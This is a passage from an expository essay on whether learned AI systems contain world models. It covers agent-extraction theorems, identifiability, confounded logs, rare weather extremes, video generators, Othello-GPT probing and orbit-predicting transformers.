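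They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps and queried them on goals of various depths. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it does not show that an agent built without a model will develop one.

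### Random choices and average performance

Many learning agents choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to them, but only for failure rates below one half. The ramp example shows why. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its opening action and then carries out the task perfectly, it succeeds half the time whatever the value of k. The best possible success rate is at most 100%, so the robot's failure rate is at most one half, yet its choices reveal nothing about the ramp. The claim that even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model therefore holds only for deterministic agents.

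The guarantee is also weaker for random agents. For the ramp with ten attempts and no failures, Cifuentes's formula allows an error of 0.32 instead of 0.145. The difference almost disappears with 1,000 attempts, where the figures are 0.019 and 0.014.

Cifuentes also requires competence at fewer goals. The choice about the ramp, written out in full, covers 1,024 sequences, one for each possible order of successes and failures. His version requires competence only at goals that offer a choice between two sequences, and its error still shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

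Nayebi replaces the failure rate that must hold for every goal with average regret over a set of test goals. He treats each test as a bet. At k = 7, the wrong bet on the ramp loses 38% of the best possible chance of success, so a robot with 5% regret on that question can bet wrongly at most 13% of the time. At k = 5, the wrong bet loses 82%, so the limit falls to 6%. Summing the betting probabilities over all values of k gives an estimate of the transition probability. An average is much easier to measure than a worst case, but with an average regret of 5%, the error bound is always at least 0.05, however many attempts the tasks involve.

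Nayebi recovers the probable effect of each action, provided that choosing an action amounts to intervening from outside. He proves that this doesn't settle counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the robot drives up the ramp normally and slips on a wet patch. Knowing that driving normally and taking a run-up each work 70% of the time doesn't determine whether a run-up would have succeeded on that occasion. That also depends on whether the same wet patch would have stopped the run-up too.

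### What an agent must remember

In the ramp example, the robot sees the true state. Suppose instead that its camera can't distinguish a wet ramp from a dry one, and the chance of reaching the top is 0.1 when the ramp is wet and 0.9 when it is dry. The robot can still do well if it remembers whether it rained.

Nayebi proves that in such cases an agent with low regret must distinguish the two histories in its memory. If its memory were the same after rain as after sunshine, it would have to bet the same way after both. By his formula, its average regret on a bet that the next attempt will succeed would then be at least 44%, assuming rain and sunshine are equally common.

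But an observer can't necessarily work out the hidden mechanism from the robot's bets, because different mechanisms can lead to identical behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. Nayebi therefore separates what an agent must store from what an outsider can recover. Cifuentes extends the extraction theorem to partly observed environments, although Nayebi describes that extension as limited to fully observed goals.

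Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that knows its goal but must infer from experience which of several environments it is in. In the 2024 and 2025 theorems, the agent is given a description of the changed environment or the goal. Yamin and colleagues prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory when it reaches that state must differ between the two environments. Reconstructing each environment's transitions from the memory also requires assuming that the memory is good enough to predict the values of an additional set of test goals.

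ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm, illustrates this. The "up" and "down" actions are swapped in half of the episodes, and the agent can only find out by trying one. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, while three agents with some memory did so 75% to 88% of the time. When the agents first arrived at the fork, a probe could not determine from any agent's internal state whether the actions were swapped. After the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, the probe was correct at least 97% of the time.

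The theorem predicts the separation, but the success rates are harder to interpret. An agent that picked an arm at random and stuck with it would succeed half the time, so lack of memory alone doesn't explain the 19%. Yamin and colleagues blame conflicting training signals at the fork. Their recurrent agent reached only 78% even when they told it which environment it was in, which suggests that training it was itself difficult.

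### From action values to a world model

Some agents learn action values (Q-values), which are the total future reward an agent expects after taking a particular action in a particular state, usually with later rewards counting for less. Such agents are called model-free because they are not trained to predict the next state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that these agents' action values can nevertheless determine a world model.

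Suppose an action leads to cell X, worth 1, or to cell Y, worth 0.5, and the agent values the action at 0.85. The probability of X must then be 0.7, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the action might also lead to cell Z, worth 0.75, other probabilities fit too, such as 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Z. Different models can produce the same values, a problem known as value equivalence. Another goal gives the cells different values, which adds a second equation and rules out some of the models.

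Letcher and colleagues work out how many goals are enough to recover a world model from an agent's values. In a finite world where actions have deterministic outcomes, one goal is enough if its rewards are generic, meaning that no two states happen to have the same value. In a finite world with random outcomes, it is enough to have as many suitable goals as there are states. Their method for extracting the model, *P*-learning, starts with a guess and adjusts it until it agrees with the agent's values and the known rewards.

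Unlike Richens and colleagues, they experiment with agents trained without a model. In a grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the world model nearly perfectly when moves were deterministic. Recovery took 4 goals when wind disturbed the moves and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated jointed arm, they trained an agent on only four goals, all about position, and extracted a model from it. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching chosen angular velocities, which the original training had never rewarded.

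This is stronger evidence that ordinary training can produce a world model as a by-product. But the method requires access to the agent's values as well as its behaviour, and someone has to supply the reward functions. The simulated arm is also far simpler than anything seen through a camera.

### How far the theorems reach

The pole controller that always pushes towards the falling side has one goal and can't be asked to choose between two long tasks, so none of the theorems requires it to contain a model. The theorems therefore don't refute Brooks's position for narrow machines. Richens and colleagues reject it for general ones, arguing that an agent can't be trained for a wide range of long tasks without learning how the environment works. If the environment is too complex to learn, no training method can produce such an agent.

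It is less clear that any working system is general in the required sense. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a deterministic agent is imperfect and responds only to the current state and goal, no upper limit below 1 on its failure rate can hold for goals of every depth. A theorem that assumes such a limit therefore doesn't apply to these agents. A web agent, for example, may handle most pages well but depend on one crucial step, such as logging in.

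Lu and colleagues instead assess one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For the ramp, they would ask the robot to choose between exactly r successes in ten attempts and exactly r + 1. A perfect robot's choices place the probability between 0.636 and 0.727, so the midpoint of 0.682 is guaranteed to be off by at most 0.045. This narrower result suits real agents better because it allows an agent to be reliable about the ramp and wrong about the lift. But the basic version of their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent has learned only if the environment is already known.

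Richens and colleagues hope that supervisors could extract a world model from an agent that understands its environment better than they do, and learn from it. That would be valuable for safety, but their procedure requires the observer to list the environment's states and phrase goals in terms of them, so it can't be used in places like kitchens. *Math for AI safety* raises the related question of whose variables a recovered model should use, since an agent might divide up the world in ways that human concepts can't express.

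An agent can contain a world model without using it. A lookup table could list the robot's best opening action for each value of k. The entry where "wait" changes to "drive" would reveal the ramp's probability, so by the standard of the 2025 theorem the table encodes part of a world model. But it is still only a table, much like the one for noughts and crosses that Li and colleagues decline to call a model of the game. Similarly, the Reacher agent's values contained enough information to control angular velocity, but other people had to extract the model and train new policies to make use of it. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem establishes that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

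Researchers could settle whether an agent uses its world model by altering its internal state, as Radford and colleagues did with their sentiment neuron. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because assuming that an agent adapts sensibly to such changes is close to assuming that it already has a causal model. Their warning is fair when researchers assume that the agent adapts sensibly, but applies much less when they measure whether it does.

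## What training data leaves out of the world

Most learned world models are trained on recordings, such as video, sensor logs or weather archives. A network can predict these recordings perfectly and still be wrong about the world, because more than one world could have produced them.

### Different worlds behind the same recordings

Suppose a camera above a table films a puck that people keep pushing around. The puck's distances east and north of the centre vary independently, following bell curves of equal width. A designer wants a network to learn these two distances from the images alone and store them as two separate numbers.

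A hidden quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited observations would be enough to determine it. Independent component analysis is a method for recovering independent hidden quantities from observations that mix them. When each observation is a weighted sum, as when two microphones pick up two speakers, the method works as long as at most one of the quantities has a bell-shaped distribution. Only the order and scale of the quantities remain undetermined. An image depends on the puck's position in a more complicated, nonlinear way. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that, without further assumptions, the nonlinear problem always has infinitely many solutions.

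We can see why with the puck by rotating every position anticlockwise about the centre, by 90 degrees for every 10 cm of distance from it. Pucks 10, 20 and 30 cm east of the centre end up 10 cm north, 20 cm west and 30 cm south of it. Positions are distributed equally in every direction from the centre, so rotating them by an amount that depends only on distance leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The two new coordinates are therefore independent and have bell-shaped distributions, like the true ones, but each depends on both true coordinates. A network that stores the new coordinates can still reproduce every image, because a decoder can undo the rotation.

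No information is lost, so this network could be a faithful model in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's sense. But the two distances are no longer separate, so a designer who deleted one of the numbers to ignore north–south movement would lose part of the east–west movement too. LeWorldModel's training objective doesn't rule this out. The swirled coordinates have the bell-shaped spread that the objective rewards, and if the puck's motion is predictable, a flexible enough predictor makes no errors with either set of coordinates.

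Extra assumptions can restore identifiability. Suppose people push the puck mostly east–west on some days and mostly north–south on others, and the network receives the date. Each day's cloud is now a long ellipse, which the swirl would twist into a spiral whose coordinates are no longer independent. In 2016 Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka turned this idea into a training method in which a network learns to guess which stretch of time each observation came from. They proved that the method, with a final linear step, recovers each hidden quantity separately, up to order and some distortion of its scale, if the quantities vary differently enough from one stretch to the next. Other proofs assume that each quantity has its own pattern of change over time, or restrict how the image can depend on the hidden quantities. Someone has to know enough about the world to choose the right assumption, because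 the method can return plausible-looking numbers even when the assumption is false.

### When prediction does recover a map

The order of observations can reveal how places are connected. A camera that moves one step at a time can be at most five steps from where it started after five moves, so views close in time come from places close together. Gornet's Caltech thesis, *Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping* (2027, defended July 2026), proves that under certain conditions a model that can produce exactly the same sequences of views as the real environment must contain the same map.

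In the simplest version, the environment is a set of places with connections between them, and the sequences come from walks of a fixed length. The walks must cover every place and connection. The first view must reveal where a walk began, and the places one step from any given place must all look different from each other. No two places can have the same set of possible future views. Under these conditions, we can follow a real walk and the model's version of it side by side, pair up their places, and find that every connection matches.

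Without them, a model can predict correctly from the wrong map. An endless corridor whose doors repeat red, green, blue produces the same views as a circular corridor with only three doors, one of each colour, so no amount of walking and looking can distinguish the two. Gornet's own example is a flat grid whose views repeat every few columns, which a predictor would represent as a cylinder.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. If walks can begin anywhere, every place has to look different, which makes the problem much easier. The theorem is more informative when walks begin at a few recognisable spots. Gornet also applies the conditions to the model's own map. A model with six latent states in a ring would predict the views in the three-door corridor perfectly while storing each door twice. The theorem's assumptions exclude this model, but training only for prediction would not exclude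 it.

Gornet extends the result to continuous spaces, where the recovered map keeps the right connections between places but may distort the distances. The thesis also reports that a neural network trained to predict visual scenes recovered the geometry of a simulated natural environment. This suggests that approximate prediction can sometimes be enough, although the theorem assumes an exact match.

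### A skipper who feels the current

Recordings of people's actions can be misleading about what those actions cause. Suppose that in one minute a boat's engine moves it 10 m east or west, while a current carries it 15 m east or west with equal probability. The skipper feels the current and always steers against it, but the log records only the thrust and the boat's movement.

| Thrust | Current flows east | Current flows west |
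|---|---|---|
| West | 5 m east (logged) | 25 m west (never logged) |
| East | 25 m east (never logged) | 5 m west (logged) |

In the log, thrusting west always moves the boat 5 m east, and thrusting east always moves it 5 m west. A model that learns this rule makes no errors on the log, or on any future log from the same skipper. But an autopilot that used the model to go east would thrust west. Since the autopilot can't sense the current, it would move the boat 10 m west on average.

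More data from the same skipper wouldn't help. Even if the skipper steered the wrong way one time in ten, the logged movement would still average 2 m east for westward thrust and 2 m west for eastward thrust, which is backwards. Recording the current would solve the problem, and so would choosing the thrust by tossing a coin. With the coin toss, the averages would be 10 m west for westward thrust and 10 m east for eastward thrust, which are the true average effects.

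*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) states two general conditions: the logged actions must depend only on information the model also receives, apart from independent randomness, and the log must include the actions that people will later ask about. An autopilot that steers from the same camera images the model receives, with some random variation, meets the first condition. Ordinary video doesn't record actions. The survey *World Models* treats it as an open question whether a system can learn how an environment works from passive video alone or has to act in it.

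### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose the thrust directions in the log are now chosen by coin toss, so the model's average predictions are correct. The boat thrusts west and ends up 5 m east. The model predicts that it would have ended up 10 m east if it had thrust east, but this prediction doesn't account for what can be inferred about the current from the actual outcome.

*Counterfactual World Models* treats the difference between the outcome and the prediction as the trace of the hidden current, and carries it over to the other action:

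estimate = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

With east as positive, this gives 5 + 10 − (−10) = 25 m east, which matches the table. The method needs no further training, but it does need a model of what actions cause. With the model learned from the skipper's log, the same rule gives 5 + (−5) − 5 = −5, or 5 m west.

The paper proves that ordinary recordings alone can't justify any such rule, because they never show the results of two actions under the same hidden conditions. For the same reason, the delivery robot's success rates didn't show whether a run-up would have got it past the wet patch.

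The rule is exactly right if the effects of the hidden factor and the action add up, as those of the current and the thrust do. It fails if the hidden factor changes how strongly the action works. Suppose a worn motor delivers either 50% or 100% of its command, with equal probability. The vehicle is commanded to move 10 m forward and moves 5 m, which is 2.5 m less than the average prediction. For a command of 10 m backwards, the rule subtracts 2.5 from the average prediction of −7.5 and gets −10. The true answer is −5, so ignoring the first outcome and predicting −7.5 would have been more accurate.

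Many physical systems are nearly additive over short periods. Thrust and current, for example, are separate forces, and one changes the effect of the other only by moving the boat to where conditions differ. The resulting error shrinks with the square of the duration, and the paper proves that no method using the same information can guarantee a better rate. Collisions are an exception, because a slightly different push can determine whether two objects touch. The error is also larger when currents vary over short distances. In a simulation with eddies five boat lengths across, the rule with exact average predictions left 8% of the squared error that remained when the outcome was ignored. With eddies 1.25 boat lengths across, it left 49%.

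The correction also depends on the choice of representation. Positions can be meaningfully added and subtracted, but doing the same with images leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of a boat in its new position. The main experiments therefore used frozen image encoders and applied the correction to physical quantities read from the latent state. In four simulated environments, R² for the true alternative outcome rose from 0.38–0.46 to 0.86–0.96. A predictor that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome scored about 0.5. When the hidden fault scaled the command in a simulated robot hand, R² for the corrected estimates fell below zero.

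These are large gains, but the environments were all simulated, and their designers had set the disturbances to account for about half of the variation in outcomes. Ordinary logs can sometimes be used to detect a hidden factor that scales the command, but not to rule one out. The correction helps with later decisions only if the disturbance lasts. It raised planning success from 4–25% to 11–51% when a fault persisted over three steps, but made little difference when the disturbance changed at every step.

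### Events that seldom reach the data

People choose what to record and what to keep. Suppose a robot tries to pick up a cup 1,000 times and fails 300 times. Its operators keep all 700 successes but only ten of the failures, deleting the rest as useless. In the remaining data, 98.6% of attempts succeed, so a network that matches the data perfectly will overestimate the true success rate of 70%. This kind of selection could contribute to robot models that show failed grasps as successes. If the operators know how many failures they deleted, they can count each remaining failure 30 times during training. This corrects the proportion, but ten recordings may still miss many of the ways a cup can slip.

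Some events are scarce even in a complete record. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so it does little to correct large errors on rare events. If one example in 10,000 shows a rare event, and the error on it is a hundred times the usual, the average rises by only about 1%. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) names this imbalance as one possible reason why learned weather models often underestimate the peaks of heatwaves and cyclones.

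*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than numerical models, which calculate the weather from physical equations. But Pangu-Weather did poorly on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A plausible explanation is that its training data included too few of these tracks, but confirming this would require retraining the model on more of them.

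Giving rare examples more weight can help a network learn from them, but only if the data contain some.

### Speeds outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulated clips, so they knew exactly which sizes and speeds the training data covered. The clips showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball following a curved path under gravity. Each generator received the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to determine the speed, and produced the rest.

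For a ball moving at constant speed within the training range, a generator with 310 million parameters and 3 million training clips had an average velocity error of 0.012. The measuring procedure alone had an error of 0.010 on true clips, so the generator was almost perfect. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error there. A smaller generator had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

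The generators could fill small gaps in the range of training speeds, but not wide ones. When Kang and colleagues left out a wide band of medium speeds, balls that started at those speeds sped up or slowed down to match the training clips. With a narrower gap, most predictions were correct. In another test, the training clips showed only fast balls, moving in both directions. Slow balls then sometimes reversed direction mid-clip, although nothing had hit them. Kang and colleagues conclude that the generators imitated the most similar training clip instead of learning the law of inertia.

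They also tested which features matter most for similarity. After training the generators on red balls and blue squares, they started clips with blue balls or red squares. The blue balls turned into squares and the red squares turned into balls in all 1,400 tests. Similar comparisons of other pairs of features showed that the generators matched colour first, then size, then velocity, and shape last. The training clips didn't determine what a blue ball should do, so the result depended on the generators' own tendency to prioritise colour, which has no effect on how a ball moves.

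Unfamiliar combinations of familiar objects were less of a problem. In a more complex simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which allows 70 combinations. People judged 67% of the videos of new combinations to be physically abnormal when training had covered six combinations, but only 10% when it had covered 60. The larger training set also had ten times as many clips, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. However, the generator trained on six combinations produced abnormal videos only 3% of the time for those six, which suggests that its failures on new combinations were due more to a lack of variety than to a lack of clips.

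These generators were small and trained on very simple clips, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the survey *World Models* reaches a compatible conclusion about later video generators, that they capture regularities that go along with physics, such as objects generally falling downwards, but do not enforce physical laws. The survey summarises other research and does not repeat the experiment with larger models. Repeating it with a commercial generator would be difficult, because outsiders rarely know what its training data cover.

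### Storms stronger than any in the archive

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on the real atmosphere. FourCastNet, a learned weather model, predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and builds longer forecasts by rollout. Its training data cover 1979 to 2015 and come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Sun and colleagues removed every sample in which the lowest sea-level pressure in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this threshold removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. They then retrained the model on the remaining samples and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

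Removing the strong storms also made the training set 25% smaller. To check whether the smaller size mattered, they trained another version on an equally small set that kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

FourCastNet forecast the intensification fairly well when its training data included strong storms, even with the smaller set, but failed without them. Hurricane Lee strengthened rapidly in 2023 to a pressure below 970 hPa, but the retrained model forecast a weakening and then a slow recovery, staying above 980 hPa throughout. When forecasts began after a storm had already become stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken, much as Kang's generators pulled unfamiliar speeds back towards familiar ones. The model's scores for global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks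 were about as good as before, so a forecaster would have had no warning of the problem.

The retrained model had still learned from storms outside the tropics that had equally low pressure. These storms didn't help, probably because they get their energy differently. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive them, whereas tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released as water vapour condenses.

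Training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean helped the model forecast them in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model forecast Category 5 storms in that region much better than when they removed strong storms everywhere. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. This is encouraging because a model may be able to forecast a storm unprecedented in one region if its training data includes similar storms elsewhere.

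The missing examples are a better explanation for the failure than the possibility that the model had not learned the physics of cyclones. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, a cyclone's winds approximately balance its pressure differences. The model's forecasts broke this balance near the storm's centre, but the fully trained model broke it about as badly and still forecast the storms. Enforcing the balance therefore might not fix the problem.

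Sun and colleagues studied one model and one kind of extreme weather. They expect other learned weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they did not test this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The versions built for operational use had a larger advantage over a leading conventional forecasting system near cyclones than globally. This shows progress on cyclones in general, but it leaves open whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

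Synthetic storms might fill the gap. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start with a real storm and repeatedly make small changes to the initial weather until a forecasting model turns it into an extreme one. They altered Hurricane Fiona of 2022 so that it followed a track like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. One use they suggest for such storms is as training data. Sun and colleagues think physics-based models are a more promising source of synthetic storms than generative AI, which hasn't yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its training data.

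## Experiments in small worlds whose rules are known

Unlike with a hurricane, researchers know the rules that govern a board game or a simulated pendulum and its exact state at every step, so they can check a learned model against both.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and their colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on games recorded only as lists of the squares played. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to continue games with moves that were almost always legal.

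The researchers then fitted probes to test whether the network's internal state encoded each square as empty, black or white. Probes that were small neural networks read the board well, and much better than probes that used weighted sums. Next, the researchers altered the internal state until the probe classified a disc as the other colour. The network's predicted moves then mostly fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The network's representation of the board was therefore a causal world model in the sense explained earlier.

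In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that weighted sums worked after all if the probe classified discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The network records each disc relative to the player whose turn it is, so a black disc's code changes with every move. The earlier weighted sums failed because the researchers had looked for the wrong description of the board, and any probe can fail this way.

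In 2024 a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that the network computes the board using a large collection of rules of thumb. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because many partial rules can together produce a mostly correct board.

### Two histories, one place

The ability to predict legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model. Suppose a robot in a corridor of 1,000 positions can step left, step right or stay put. A program that ignores the robot's position and treats every move as legal makes mistakes only at the two ends.

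*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces stricter tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s, by which two histories count as leading to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

In a corridor shortened to five positions, a robot that starts at position 1 ends at position 2 after either "right" or "right, right, left". A model that tracks the position must therefore accept the same continuations after both histories. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* calls the test of this property "sequence compression". A model fails the test if it treats one state as several.

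The other test, sequence distinction, detects when a model treats different states as the same. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same three next moves, so looking one move ahead can't distinguish them. But two steps left are legal only from position 3, and three steps right are legal only from position 2. A model that tracks the position must reflect both differences. The shortest continuations that distinguish two states form what the researchers call the Myhill–Nerode boundary.

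*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* applied these tests to networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The networks did well on the usual checks but badly on compression. A network trained on random walks through the streets scored 100% on one compression measure when the test covered only the next turn, but only 50% with the full boundary. The network therefore often treated two routes to the same junction as if they led to different places.

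This helps explain why the network giving directions in Manhattan, mentioned earlier, failed more often when forced to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its chosen turns with other legal ones, the share of successful trips fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

Othello-GPT gave more mixed results. The version trained on synthetic games passed the new tests and played almost perfectly whatever detours it was forced to take, but the version trained on championship games failed immediately. A plausible reason is that good players avoid bad moves, so championship games rarely show what happens after one. But the championship collection was also far smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

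### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

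One study simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide, and treated each bin as a symbol. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next symbol.

The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. After 100 steps, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

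To test what the network had learned beyond orbits, Vafa and colleagues examined its **inductive bias**, the kind of pattern a learner tends to assume when a few examples leave many possibilities open. In their method, the *inductive bias probe*, they retrain the network on small artificial tasks and examine how it fills in the missing answers. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method doesn't read the network's internal state.

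In the five-position corridor, for example, the researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and retrain the network on 100 example histories with their labels. They then check which labels it predicts for new histories, and repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the network has learned to represent histories by position, two histories that end at the same position should always get matching labels, while two that end at different positions should often get different ones.

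Planetary states are continuous, so the researchers needed a different comparison. They generated 100 tasks in which the correct answer was a weighted sum of the quantities in Newton's state, such as relative positions and velocities. They compared the retrained transformer with an "oracle", a simple model given the state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

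A more concrete test used the gravitational force itself:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers retrained the transformer to predict forces in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, but its predictions at the other points were poor.

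They then retrained it on thousands of solar systems to predict only the strength of the force. They ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that predicted each force from the two most similar known states.

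The five formulas are better evidence that the transformer's predicted forces follow no simple law than that it contains five strange laws of gravity. A formula search always returns a formula, even when no simple law fits. Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. One uses the cosine of a cosine, which always lies between 0.54 and 1, so that formula varies by less than a factor of two, although the planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000.

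The comparison is also uneven, because only the oracle received the masses directly. The transformer couldn't infer a planet's mass from a record of positions, since that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the retraining data, which in principle fixes the scale for that system.

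Two other results suggest that the missing masses don't explain the failure. For our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion depends on both masses. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which falls with distance but is still wrong.

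They also gave three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions in five solar systems and a few of the forces. Most of the predictions were poor. But they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the test measured whether the models would recognise a familiar law without being told to look for one. All three models date from 2025, and the result doesn't show how newer ones would do.

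### What a network carries over to a new task

Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to corridors with two to five positions and to Othello, using five types of network. The probe gives two scores. The first measures how consistently a network gives the same answer for histories that end in the same state, and the second measures how often it gives different answers for histories that end in different states. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

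The networks scored well on the shortest corridors and worse as the number of positions grew. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for separating different ones, although its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62.

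When the researchers retrained the Othello networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks were also worse at separating two boards with the same legal moves than two boards with different ones. Mamba, another type of network with a running memory, had separation scores of 0.49 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.73 for boards with different ones. The researchers conclude that the networks group states by their legal next moves.

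This grouping would be a poor abstraction for planning. Positions 2, 3 and 4 in the corridor all allow the same moves, but a step to the left reaches the end only from position 2. A network that stored only the group couldn't predict which moves would be legal after that step. The transformer can avoid this problem while playing because it processes the whole list of moves again at every turn, but the lost information becomes a problem when it has to use the board for something else.

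The scores may not predict how well a network will do on other tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on three new questions about the Othello board, such as which colour has more discs, and reported that those with better inductive bias did better. However, they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published tables gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks, so networks with a higher combined score tended to do worse. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of the −0.96 correlation.

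The transformer is the simplest example of the problem. Pretraining on Othello games left its first score at about 0.70 and lowered its second from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet the pretrained version identified which colour has more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained version. Pretraining had clearly given the network something useful that the scores did not reflect. This makes the scores less reliable as a general measure, but it does not weaken the finding about orbits, which also rests on the predicted forces.

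### Kepler or Newton

One transformer's failure to represent gravity doesn't show that transformers in general can't. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified three features of the original design that could have caused the failure, and changed them one at a time.

The first was the division of space into bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it must learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's group had released and found that weighted sums of the numbers in each list recovered the bin's coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately compute distances or a force that depends on the distance squared.

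In a simpler task with points moving back and forth along a line, the error in this learned map, measured as 1 − R², rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the number of bins doubled and fell by a factor of about 2.2 when the amount of data doubled. Doubling the bins without increasing the error therefore requires more than twice as much data. The simplest solution is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

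Vafa's group had tried predicting coordinates without bins and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors in the coordinates accumulate during a rollout until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away, whereas bins limit the errors by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. They added random noise to the past positions during training to make the network less sensitive to small errors in its inputs. With the right amount of noise, the version without bins predicted orbits better than the best version with bins at every training set size they tried.

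These two changes, smooth coordinates and stable rollouts, led to a Kepler-like model. When the network received up to 100 past positions, weighted sums of its internal state gave the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the gravitational force with an R² of only about 0.9. Every simulated path covered at least one full revolution, so the network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

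For their third change, Liu and colleagues limited the network to the current and previous positions, which produced a Newton-like model. The R² for the force rose to about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

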